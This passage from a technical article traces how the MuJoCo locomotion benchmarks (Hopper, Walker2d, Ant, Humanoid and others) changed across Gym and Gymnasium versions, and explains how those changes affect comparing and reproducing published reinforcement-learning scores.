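Version 1 also introduced reward thresholds. A threshold doesn't affect the reward, end the episode or appear in the robot's observations. A shorter time limit makes it harder to reach. Hopper must average about 2.8 m/s to reach its threshold of 3,800 in 1,000 steps, and would need 6.6 m/s to reach it in 500.

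For version 2, OpenAI moved the tasks to a rewritten mujoco-py. OpenAI's *Releases* page for the package lists an upgrade to MuJoCo 1.50, including improvements to contact handling. This change justified a new version number because a running robot gets all its forward push from contact with the ground, so the same policy could move differently in the new simulator even with an identical reward formula.

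Version 3 let users change the reward weights, the healthy range and the randomness of the starting pose when they created a task. Hopper's default limits were the same as they are now, according to code reproduced in the blog post *2020 01 12 Mujoco* (2020).

A month after releasing version 3, OpenAI made the camera follow the robot without changing the version number. This doesn't affect the reward or the default observations, but a policy that learns from rendered images gets different images than before unless the user restores the old camera with `rgb_rendering_tracking=False`.

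Version 4 mainly changed the simulator package, replacing mujoco-py with DeepMind's. In the release notes, the developers expected training curves to match those of version 3 except in Ant, where they had changed the handling of contact forces.

Version 4 also stopped accepting `xml_file`, the argument for loading a different robot model, and Humanoid lost its contact-cost settings. Most reward weights stayed adjustable. The Farama Foundation's page for Walker2d-v4 shows how to change the control-cost weight, but it incorrectly lists `xml_file` as an option.

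The first Gym releases with version 4, 0.24.0 and 0.24.1, also had large bugs, and the Farama Foundation strongly discouraged people from using them when it released 0.25.0 in July 2022. The release notes don't link those bugs to the locomotion tasks, but a paper that used either release is worth checking more carefully.

Gym 0.22.0, released in February 2022, switched to a different random number generator. The same seed can therefore produce a different starting pose before and after that release. The starting poses still come from the same range, so average scores over many episodes shouldn't change, but old runs can't be replayed exactly.

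### Which changes affect the task

The next table groups the changes by the part of the task they affect. It omits simulator changes, which can affect how every robot moves.

| Version | Change | Tasks | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time limit raised to 1,000 steps | all six | termination (time limit) |
| 1 | Reward thresholds added | some | logging |
| 2 and 3, from Gym 0.21.0 | Robot altered | Humanoid | robot model |
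| 3 | Reward weights adjustable | all six | reward (optional) |
| 3 | Healthy ranges adjustable | tasks with a fall rule | termination (optional) |
| 4 | Contact cost off by default | Ant | reward |
| 4 | Contact cost missing | Humanoid | reward |
| 4 | Contact forces off by default | Ant | observation |
| 4 | `xml_file` removed | tasks that had it | robot model (optional) |
| 5 | No alive bonus on an unhealthy step | Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid | reward |
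| 5 | Contact cost restored | Ant, Humanoid | reward |
| 5 | Equal friction for both feet | Walker2d | robot model |
| 5 | Contact forces on by default | Ant | observation |
| 5 | Constant zeros removed | Ant, Humanoid | observation |
| 5 | Reward terms added, renamed or corrected | several | logging |

Hopper changed very little between versions 4 and 5. Apart from the alive bonus, the changes listed on its page concern options, camera settings and the information returned for logging. Version 5 changed Humanoid much more, altering both its reward and its observations.

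Version 5 cut Humanoid's observation from 376 numbers to 348 by removing 28 that were always zero. Ten of these described the worldbody's mass and inertia, six described its velocity, and six described the external forces on it. The other six were motor forces on the robot's root, which has no motor. A policy trained on version 4 takes 376 inputs, so it won't run unchanged on version 5. Deleting the 28 inputs and their weights from its first layer would fix this without changing its actions.

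Version 5 also added a `frame_skip` argument, which sets the number of simulator steps per action. Doubling it in Hopper from 4 to 8 raises dt from 0.008 to 0.016 seconds. A full episode then lasts 16 seconds instead of 8, and a metre of travel earns 62.5 points instead of 125. Moving at 1 m/s still earns as much per step as the alive bonus. The Farama Foundation recommends a dt between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds for other robots, and the defaults for Hopper and Walker2d are slightly below that range.

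Users can also load a different robot into Ant-v5, which keeps the same environment name but usually requires a new healthy range. For the four-legged robot ANYmal, the foundation sets the height limits to 0.48 and 0.68 m. That range is 20 cm wide, compared with 80 cm for the default Ant, so it rules out many more crouching and jumping gaits.

### The alive bonus on the falling step

Before version 5, a robot received the alive bonus on every step, "even if the Hopper was unhealthy", according to the Farama Foundation. Under the default settings, a fallen hopper couldn't keep collecting the bonus, because the episode ended as soon as it became unhealthy.

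In simplified form, versions 3 and 4 calculated the bonus like this:

```python
bonus = float(is_healthy or terminate_when_unhealthy) * healthy_reward
```

Version 5 checks only the robot's health:

```python
bonus = is_healthy * healthy_reward
```

With the fall rule on, `terminate_when_unhealthy` is true, so the older expression always pays the bonus. With the rule off, the older expression pays it only if the robot is healthy. This gives four cases for Hopper:

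| Fall rule | State after the step | Bonus in versions 3 and 4 | Bonus in version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | healthy | 1 | 1 |
| on | unhealthy, episode ends | 1 | 0 |
| off | healthy | 1 | 1 |
| off | unhealthy, episode continues | 0 | 0 |

The two versions differ only on the step that ends the episode. (Version 2 added the bonus on every step and had no option to turn the fall rule off, so it paid the same as version 3 under the default settings.)

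Suppose a hopper is healthy after each of its first 19 steps, then falls on step 20 and becomes unhealthy. It gets 20 bonuses in earlier versions and 19 in version 5. For a humanoid that falls on step 20, the bonuses add up to 100 points in earlier versions and 95 in version 5. A robot that never leaves the healthy range gets the same total bonus in version 5 as in earlier versions.

The Farama Foundation's documentation for Walker2d-v4 already described the corrected behaviour, defining the bonus as a reward for being healthy after the time step. Someone who reimplemented Walker2d-v4 from that description would have used the version 5 rule.

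The correction also slightly increases the discounted return that a robot loses by falling. A robot that falls now loses that step's bonus in addition to the later bonuses it already lost under the old rule. With γ = 0.99, the loss rises by about 1%, from 99 to 100 points in Hopper and from 495 to 500 in Humanoid.

The Farama Foundation reports that the correction results in "faster learning", but its announcement gives no figures and refers readers to a GitHub discussion for details. A noticeable effect is surprising for such a small change, but the way many algorithms learn may explain it.

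At the start of training, the value estimates of TD3, SAC and similar algorithms are usually close to zero, so the immediate reward makes up most of the target they learn from. For a hopper that is barely moving, the old rule gives a target of about 1 both for a safe step and for a step on which it falls. The algorithm can't distinguish the two until it has learned that safe states lead to further rewards. Under the new rule, the target is about 1 for the safe step and about 0 for the fall, so the first updates already favour staying up.

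If this explanation is right, the benefit should be greatest early in training. Once the algorithm estimates the value of a safe state at 100 or more, one extra point makes little difference. The correction should also matter less to methods that compare whole episodes, such as the random search used by Mania and colleagues. The correction lowers the score of every episode that ends in a fall by the same amount, so it doesn't change which of two falling policies scores higher.

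Hopper is the best task for testing the effect of the bonus, because nothing else about its default behaviour changed in version 5. A researcher could train the same algorithm on Hopper-v4 and Hopper-v5 with the same mujoco package and compare how quickly the robots learn to stay up. The same experiment on Humanoid would mix the effect of the bonus with those of the contact cost and the smaller observation.

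### Walker2d's unequal feet

In versions 2 to 4, Walker2d's left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9. Version 5 sets both to 1.9. According to the Farama Foundation, the right foot now slides less and takes more force to move.

The friction coefficient limits how hard a foot can push along the ground before it slips. If a foot presses down with 10 newtons, it can push horizontally with up to 9 newtons at a coefficient of 0.9, or 19 newtons at 1.9. The old left foot could therefore push more than twice as hard along the ground as the right under the same load. The right foot slipped when the force on it was more than 42 degrees from vertical, and the left slipped beyond 62 degrees.

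The difference wouldn't affect a gait gentle enough to stay within both friction limits. But a walker that accelerates hard or takes long strides could gain speed by pushing mainly with its left leg. The right foot was also easier to drag, because sliding it under a 10-newton load met 9 newtons of resistance instead of 19. The old model thus favoured a limp.

Users could easily mistake this for a fault in the learning algorithm. Some lopsided gaits are likely in any version, because neither the reward nor the fall rule requires symmetry. In version 5, however, the two legs have the same grip, so swapping their movements should not change the return, and chance should determine which leg a lopsided walker relies on more. In versions 2 to 4, we expect that to be the left leg more often.

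Neither the Walker2D page nor the version 5 announcement gives a measured effect on scores or symmetry. Scores could rise or fall, because more grip lets the right foot push harder but also slows a walker that drags that foot. To measure symmetry, a researcher could train policies from many random seeds and record how much each foot pushes.

The effect on scores can be separated from that of the alive bonus. Version 5 loads a new model file called `walker2d_v5.xml`, and version 4 still uses `walker2d.xml`. A user can therefore combine the new reward with the old feet:

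```python
env = gym.make("Walker2d-v5", xml_file="walker2d.xml")
```

Comparing this environment with the standard Walker2d-v5 shows the effect of friction. Comparing it with Walker2d-v4 shows the effect of the alive bonus.

The unequal values were probably an oversight. The *2020 01 12 Mujoco* post includes Hopper's model, in which the foot has a friction coefficient of 2.0 and the thigh and lower leg have 0.9. Walker2d builds on Hopper, so its right foot may have kept the value meant for the rest of the leg.

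### The Humanoid that changed without a new number

On October 2, 2021, Gym 0.21.0 introduced a slightly different Humanoid model. The developers replaced the old model in both Humanoid-v2 and Humanoid-v3 instead of creating a Humanoid-v4. The Farama Foundation now warns that training results from before and after this release "are not comparable".

The Humanoid does not appear in the list of changes for Gym 0.21.0. The list does include a small correction to the physics of Pendulum, another control task, and gives that correction as the reason the developers raised Pendulum's version number. They therefore applied the rule to Pendulum but missed the Humanoid in the same release.

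By then, researchers had been using Humanoid-v2 for more than three and a half years and Humanoid-v3 for more than two and a half. To identify the robot in a paper that used either version, a reader also needs the number of the Gym release:

| Environment | Gym release | Robot model |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-v2 or Humanoid-v3 | below 0.21.0 | original |
| Humanoid-v2 or Humanoid-v3 | 0.21.0 or later | altered |

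The foundation calls the change slight and doesn't describe it on the Humanoid page. Even a slight change to the robot can affect a policy that has to keep it balanced for 1,000 steps. The warning is about training results, so retraining on the new model doesn't make the scores comparable.

A new MuJoCo release can also change how a task behaves while the task's name stays the same. MuJoCo's developers sometimes reorder arithmetic operations, which changes how results are rounded, so the Farama Foundation warns that exact behaviour varies slightly between releases. In a run with many contacts, these small differences can grow until a robot with the same policy and seed moves differently in two releases.

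Pusher, a robot-arm task in the same collection, is a more serious example. Its model made the block the arm pushes lighter than air, which caused problems from mujoco 3 onwards. According to Ecosyste.ms, the developers disabled Pusher-v4 on those releases and corrected the model in version 5. Disabling Pusher-v4 prevented people from publishing new scores for a different task under the same name.

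### Faults in the logs

The environment returns its logging values in `info`. Errors in these values don't change the robot's reward or training, but they can mislead someone who uses them to explain a score.

Besides the mix-up of the two costs in Ant's log, the Farama Foundation lists a bug that left the weight out of the logged control cost. With a weight of 0.1, the logged cost would be ten times what the environment subtracted from the reward.

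Logged positions in Humanoid were one simulator step behind. The default simulator step is 0.003 seconds, so for a humanoid running at 5 m/s, the logged position was off by about 1.5 cm. This error is negligible over a whole episode, but it could matter to someone checking the reward for a single step by hand.

Version 5 also made the names of the reward terms more consistent. In Humanoid, `reward_alive` became `reward_survive`, `reward_linvel` became `reward_forward` and `reward_quadctrl` became `reward_ctrl`. In HalfCheetah, `reward_run` became `reward_forward`. A script that looks for the old names will stop with an error, or record zeros if it defaults to zero for missing values.

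Hopper and Walker2d now return the forward reward, alive bonus and control cost separately. A researcher can add up each term over an episode to see whether a score of 1,000 came from standing or from moving. The reset function also returns information about the starting state, which makes it easier to calculate the exact distance travelled.

### The old versions today

The Farama Foundation moved versions 2 and 3 from Gymnasium to a separate package, Gymnasium-Robotics, with the release of Gymnasium 1.2.0 on June 27, 2025. Both versions depend on mujoco-py, which was no longer maintained and made it harder to support Python 3.13. Users who install Gymnasium-Robotics can still create Humanoid-v3 under its old name. Gymnasium doesn't include versions 0 and 1.

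The move also switched the old tasks to a package called mujoco-py-cython3 by default, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gymnasium-robotics*. Users can install the original mujoco-py instead, which is safer for reproducing an old result. Even this probably isn't enough for Humanoid results from before October 2021, because the robot model changed before Gymnasium split from Gym. Reproducing those results requires a Gym release earlier than 0.21.0 or a copy of the original model.

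Other libraries may use the old names differently. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* page lists versions 4 and 5 as the current official tasks and some version 2 and 3 names as aliases, kept so that older programs still run. EnvPool uses mujoco 3.6.0 for all of them, so its Ant-v3 runs on a much newer simulator than the original did.

Version 5 is still the latest version of the six locomotion tasks. Gymnasium 1.3.0, released on April 22, 2026, didn't introduce a new version of the MuJoCo tasks.

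## Comparing published results across versions

Researchers use the published scores for these tasks in three ways:

- A cross-paper comparison sets a score from one paper beside a score from another. Tianshou's *Benchmark* page lists the learning library's own results, from 10 random seeds per task, next to figures from the TD3, SAC, PPO and ACKTR papers and other sources. Some of its numbers are estimates from plots.
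- A within-paper ranking orders algorithms that one team ran on the same task with the same software.
- A carried ranking takes an order found on one version and assumes it holds on another. Anyone who picks an algorithm for Ant-v5 because it won on Ant-v2 relies on a carried ranking.

Rankings of algorithms within a single paper are the most reliable comparisons, while comparisons between papers are the least reliable because any difference in reward, robot or simulator directly affects the scores. There is very little direct evidence on whether a ranking found on one version of a task holds on another.

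### Does a ranking survive a faulty environment?

In the GitHub discussion that pratikac opened about the zero contact forces, one participant defended comparisons between methods tested on the same faulty version. Another user replied with the concern that papers using MuJoCo 2.0 might show algorithm Y beating algorithm X when X was still better under MuJoCo 1.5, but added that this might be unavoidable.

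Two papers can rank algorithms X and Y differently on different versions of Ant and both be right. If Y beats X on an Ant without contact forces, that result is sound for that version. The ranking may not hold on another version, because it also depends on how much each algorithm's score changes between versions. Suppose Y leads by g points on the old version, and the new version adds d_X to X's score and d_Y to Y's. The order flips only if d_X − d_Y is greater than g.

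For policies that have already been trained, the reward formula limits this difference. Restoring Ant's contact cost subtracts between 0 and 39 points per episode, so it can't reverse a lead of more than 39 points. In Humanoid, the cost depends on how hard the robot lands and can reach hundreds of points, so restoring it could reverse a 400-point lead if the leading policy lands much harder than the other.

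Retraining makes a reversal in the ranking of algorithms more likely, because the policy then also gets different observations. For example, large contact forces in the observations could do much more harm to an algorithm that doesn't rescale its inputs than to one that does.

Algorithm rankings can depend on the details of a task. Henderson and colleagues found that DDPG outscored PPO on HalfCheetah-v1 (5,037 to 3,043) but lost to it on Hopper-v1 (1,632 to 2,715). HalfCheetah and Hopper differ much more than two versions of the same task do, so these results don't show how often a version change reverses a ranking.

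Testing whether a version change affects how algorithms X and Y compare requires training both on each version with the same code and measuring how much the gap between their scores changes. Running only one algorithm on both versions isn't enough, because a 300-point drop doesn't change the ranking if every other algorithm also drops by 300.

### What the measurements show

CleanRL's *Proximal Policy Gradient (PPO)* page reports results for the same PPO code on versions 2 and 4, which is close to a test of one algorithm on two versions. CleanRL is a library of short, readable implementations. The margins below assume that each ± is a standard deviation over three runs, because the page's version 4 command uses three seeds.

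| Task | Version 2 | Version 4 | Difference | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,263 ± 1,197 | 2,906 ± 1,129 | +643 | ± 2,640 |
| Walker2d | 3,312 ± 430 | 2,891 ± 231 | −421 | ± 780 |
| Hopper | 2,311 ± 441 | 2,052 ± 314 | −260 | ± 870 |
| Humanoid | 676 ± 79 | 742 ± 156 | +66 | ± 280 |

CleanRL describes the performance as roughly the same, which is fair. Two scores went up and two went down, and every difference is well within its margin. But the margins are so wide that the data would also fit a loss of 1,000 points on Hopper. The two sets of runs also used different revisions of the code, so even a real difference might not be due to the environment.

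These spreads give an idea of what the four-part experiment would cost. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ and each combination gets n runs, the change in the gap has a standard error of 2σ/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size D at the usual 5% significance level, D must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

n ≈ 31 · σ² / D²

Detecting a change of 500 points would take about 18 training runs per combination on Hopper and about 170 on HalfCheetah, or nearly 700 in total for HalfCheetah. This may be why people more often argue about whether rankings carry over between versions than test it.

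The Gym *0.24.0* release notes provide no better evidence on the move from version 3 to version 4, because their comparison is the flawed Ant experiment described in the section on contact costs.

The Farama Foundation credits version 5's corrected alive bonus with faster learning. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking*, a 2025 paper on balancing several goals, describes version 5 as harder to control, citing the official documentation. Both can be true, since a harder task can still give a clearer training signal, but neither claim comes with a measured effect on returns.

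For Hopper, the change in the reward formula can account for at most 1 point per episode. A much larger gap between published Hopper-v4 and Hopper-v5 scores would have to come from learning, chance, the simulator or the training code.

### Seeds and code

Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah-v1 ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test across training gave p = 0.0016. This was one of 126 possible splits, so it shows that such a gap can occur but not how often it does.

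*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) reached the same conclusion for both DDPG and TRPO. It also noted that several known codebases included tools for finding the best random seed. Using such a tool and publishing only the best run can easily change a reported score more than any version change would.

Henderson and colleagues ran each algorithm five times and reported a 95% interval of 3,664 to 6,574 for DDPG on HalfCheetah-v1. That interval is more than four times as wide as CleanRL's 643-point difference between versions. Rankings within a single paper can be uncertain too. On Walker2d-v1, ACKTR's average of 2,285 was 44% higher than DDPG's 1,582, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.33).

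The choice of implementation can affect results even more than the task version. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah-v1 with the same network size, and after 2 million steps the average returns were 1,939, 834 and 205.

More recent scores vary in the same way. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports PPO returns over 10 seeds and lists its software as Gymnasium 0.29.1 and MuJoCo 3.2.2. That Gymnasium release predates version 5 of the tasks, and versions 2 and 3 need mujoco-py, so the paper's tasks were almost certainly version 4. Stable-Baselines3, another library of learning algorithms, gives PPO scores for PyBullet's robots. The next table compares the PPO averages.

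| Source of the PPO score | Task version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | 1 | 3,043 | 2,715 | 2,926 |
| OpenAI Baselines, as listed by CleanRL | 2 | 1,429 | 2,159 | 3,356 |
| CleanRL | 2 | 2,263 | 2,311 | 3,312 |
| CleanRL | 4 | 2,906 | 2,052 | 2,891 |
| *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* | 4 (inferred) | 1,744 | 3,022 | 2,487 |
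| Stable-Baselines3 | PyBullet | 1,976 | 1,567 | 1,230 |

The two version 4 scores for Hopper differ by 970 points, while CleanRL's version 2 and version 4 scores differ by 260. Matching the version number therefore removes only a small part of the uncertainty in comparing scores across papers.

### Differences in the simulator

*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) tested whether the physics itself had changed between releases. The study built old and new releases of Gym, Gymnasium and MuJoCo, gave each pair the same starting states and actions, and compared the results. Across 350 pairs and eleven environments, it found no evidence of changed dynamics.

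The one apparent exception was the inverted double pendulum, a chaotic system in which rounding error grew until thirteen pairs of releases were far apart. The releases in each pair differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ on the first step, and the difference then grew tenfold every 32 steps. At that rate it reaches 1 after about 500 steps, half the length of a locomotion episode. An exact replay on a new release can therefore fail even when the physics has not changed, so Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael recommend comparing releases on the first step.

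Their audit leaves out contact-rich locomotion, so its findings don't cover Hopper, Ant or the other locomotion tasks. According to MuJoCo's changelog, one release altered the numerical output of RK4, the method the Hopper, Ant and Humanoid models use to advance the simulation in time. The developers regard the change as a bug fix and provide no way to restore the old behaviour. It affects the starting guess for the solver that computes contacts and other constraints, so it should matter most in tasks with many contacts. Because the change comes with the simulator package, Ant-v4 results can differ even though the task's name stays the same.

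### One name, several tasks

Stable-Baselines3 lists PyBullet's robots under plain names such as Hopper and Walker2D. If someone copies a score from that table into another paper, readers can't tell from the name whether it came from PyBullet or MuJoCo. Brax also has its own HalfCheetah.

MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant* defines an Ant environment with no version number. Its description refers to the Gymnasium task, and contact forces are off by default, as in Ant-v4 but not Ant-v5. The description therefore became misleading when Gymnasium introduced Ant-v5.

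EnvPool runs old environment names on a new simulator. Its Ant-v3 returns the historical 111 observations, but users have to set `post_constraint=False` to match observations from before version 5. An Ant-v3 score from EnvPool may therefore come from a robot with working contact forces, which the robot behind a 2020 score may have lacked. EnvPool also lists Hopper's reward threshold as 6,000 instead of Gymnasium's 3,800. A hopper that never falls has to average 5 m/s to reach EnvPool's threshold and 2.8 m/s to reach Gymnasium's, so "steps until solved" is not comparable between the two libraries.

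Researchers also alter tasks for good reasons but keep the familiar name. The code released with MBPO removes the contact forces from Ant's observations, leaving 27 numbers, and cuts Humanoid's to 45 positions and velocities, so the model no longer has to predict hundreds of extra quantities. Tingwu Wang and colleagues' 2019 benchmark of model-based methods changes the rewards so a planner can calculate them from the observations.

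*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) uses Walker2d-v4, Hopper-v4 and HalfCheetah-v4 but multiplies the mass of every body part by a factor between 0.5 and 2.5. It trains on ten such robots at once and averages their training returns. Its episodes always last 1,000 steps, whereas the default hopper and walker episodes end after a fall. The paper explains these changes clearly, but a reader who notes only "Hopper-v4" and the score will wrongly compare it with scores from the default task.

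*Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) calls one of its tasks HalfCheetah-2, where the 2 stands for two objectives, not version 2. The speed objective is min(0.5 × speed, 2), so it stops increasing at 4 m/s, less than half the speed of a good HalfCheetah-v5 policy.

### D4RL and normalised scores

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes without interacting with the simulator. D4RL, released in 2020, is the most widely used collection of such recordings. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that D4RL's locomotion data came from old versions of Gym and mujoco-py, and that D4RL's creators did not store the generation settings with the data.

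Dependence on old software matters more in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from recorded data. A policy trained online in Walker2d-v5 can adapt to the right foot's higher friction, but one trained offline on recordings of the older walker has no data from the new version. If it scores badly when tested on v5, researchers can't tell whether the cause is a weak algorithm or the change in friction.

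D4RL papers usually report normalised scores:

normalised score = 100 · (R − R_random) / (R_expert − R_random)

Here R is the policy's return, and the other two values are fixed reference returns for a random policy and an expert. The formula puts all tasks on one scale, but readers can't tell from the score alone which expert's return corresponds to 100.

Minari, the Farama Foundation's library for sharing datasets, includes new locomotion data recorded on current task versions. Its expert policies earn 1.34 times the return of D4RL's on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d. If a random policy's return is close to zero, a return that scores 100 on D4RL's scale scores only about 75 on Minari's for HalfCheetah and about 67 for Walker2d. Younis and colleagues warn that the two scales are not directly comparable.

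D4RL's maze and robot-hand tasks have been regenerated on maintained software, and six offline algorithms have been trained on the results. In the smallest ant maze, IQL scored 87.7, almost the same as the published 87.5. AWAC and plain imitation scored higher on the regenerated mazes than on the originals, especially in the large ones. Rebuilding a benchmark may therefore help some algorithms more than others, which can reverse their ranking. But the recordings, the maze code and the simulator all changed together, so these results don't isolate the effect of the environment version.

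To prevent such mismatches, Minari stores the environment's settings and wrappers, the random seeds and the required package versions with each dataset. A single command rebuilds the original environment for testing. This only works if whoever recorded the data entered the package versions, and rebuilding the environment can't make a nondeterministic simulator produce identical results each time.

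### Two Humanoid scores

Mania and colleagues' random search reached a best average return of 11,600 on Humanoid in 2018. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports an average of 10,223 for its algorithm, MR.Q. The 1,377-point difference does not by itself show that the older method is better.

| What to know | Random search, 2018 | MR.Q, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1 or 2, since version 3 came out in 2019 | almost certainly 4 |
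| Robot model | original | altered model of October 2021 |
| Contact cost | subtracted, if the simulator was older than MuJoCo 2.0 | none by default |
| Statistic | best average return | mean over 10 seeds, 95% interval 9,929 to 10,498 |
| Distance covered, at least | 79 m | 63 m |

The contact cost makes the gap look too small, because MR.Q's humanoid received no penalty for hard landings. The older formula would lower its return by an unknown amount, perhaps a few hundred points. The choice of statistic makes the gap look too large, because the best result from a search is bound to be higher than the average over all seeds. The change of robot could raise or lower either score.

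Training length probably matters most. MR.Q had 1 million steps, or about 1,000 full-length episodes. A random search that tests 200 directions runs 400 episodes per update, so it would use up those steps in two or three updates once the robot could stay upright. The effect also appears in Ant. In *MuJoCo CleanRL PPO vs OpenAI/Baselines PPO*, Costa logged an Ant-v4 run that averaged about 4,900 after 10 million steps, whereas PPO averaged 1,584 after 1 million in the 2025 paper. The two results came from different code, so training length may not explain the whole gap.

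Even after subtracting a full episode of alive bonuses, the two Humanoid scores are high enough that both humanoids must have run, at averages of at least 5.3 and 4.2 m/s. Showing that either algorithm is better would require training both on the same version, with the same number of steps and the same rule for choosing which runs to report.

### Versions in papers from 2025 and 2026

Versions 4 and 5 are both still in use. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking* is a good model for reporting because it names version 5, Gymnasium 1.1.1 and MuJoCo 3.3.0, and states its modified rewards. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* lists its packages in enough detail for readers to work out the version. Yasui and colleagues' 2026 study of running gaits used HalfCheetah-v5.

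*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, which uses heavier and lighter robots, and *Repetition as Reinforcement* both still use version 4, although they date from August 2026, nearly two years after version 5 came out. *Repetition as Reinforcement* gives Ant-v4 a 111-number observation, although the default has 27. Either the researchers switched on the contact forces, which also adds the contact cost, or they took the number from a description of an older Ant. Listing the environment's arguments in the paper would show which.

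These five papers are too few to estimate how common each version is. But a version suffix is not enough to identify the task, because three of the five changed the task or left some doubt about it.

Staying with version 4 is sensible for a team that already has dozens of baseline runs on it, since switching would mean repeating them all. For ranking methods within a paper, using version 4 throughout is better than mixing old baselines with new runs on version 5, because consistency matters more than having the latest version.

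### What a paper should report

Henderson and colleagues ask for all settings, implementation details and evaluation methods, along with several seeds and a significance test. For these tasks, a useful report would include:

- the full environment name and the versions of Gymnasium (or Gym) and the MuJoCo package
- every argument that differs from the default, and any wrapper that changes the actions, observations, rewards or time limit
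- the number of training steps and seeds, the return for each seed, and what the ± stands for
- whether the score comes from the last policy or the best one, and whether the policy's noise was on during testing
- the average episode length, the distance travelled and each reward term as a separate total

Published scores may be for the last policy or the best one, a difference that is easy to overlook. Younis and colleagues report scores for the best policy because some offline algorithms collapse late in training, and they warn against comparing those scores with results for the last policy.

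In version 5, recording the reward terms and the distance takes only a few lines. In this example, `policy` is the trained policy:

```python
import gymnasium as gym
import mujoco

env = gym.make("Humanoid-v5")
print(env.spec.id, env.spec.kwargs)
print(gym.__version__, mujoco.__version__)

obs, info = env.reset(seed=0)
start = info["x_position"]
steps, totals, done = 0, {}, False

while not done:
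    obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(policy(obs))
    steps += 1
    for name, value in info.items():
        if name.startswith("reward_"):
            totals[name] = totals.get(name, 0.0) + value
    done = terminated or truncated

print(steps, "steps,", info["x_position"] - start, "metres")
print(totals)
```

With these totals, a reader can leave the contact cost out of a Humanoid-v5 return and compare the rest with a Humanoid-v4 return, which has nearly the same formula. The distance is useful even when the formulas differ, because it is in metres in every version.
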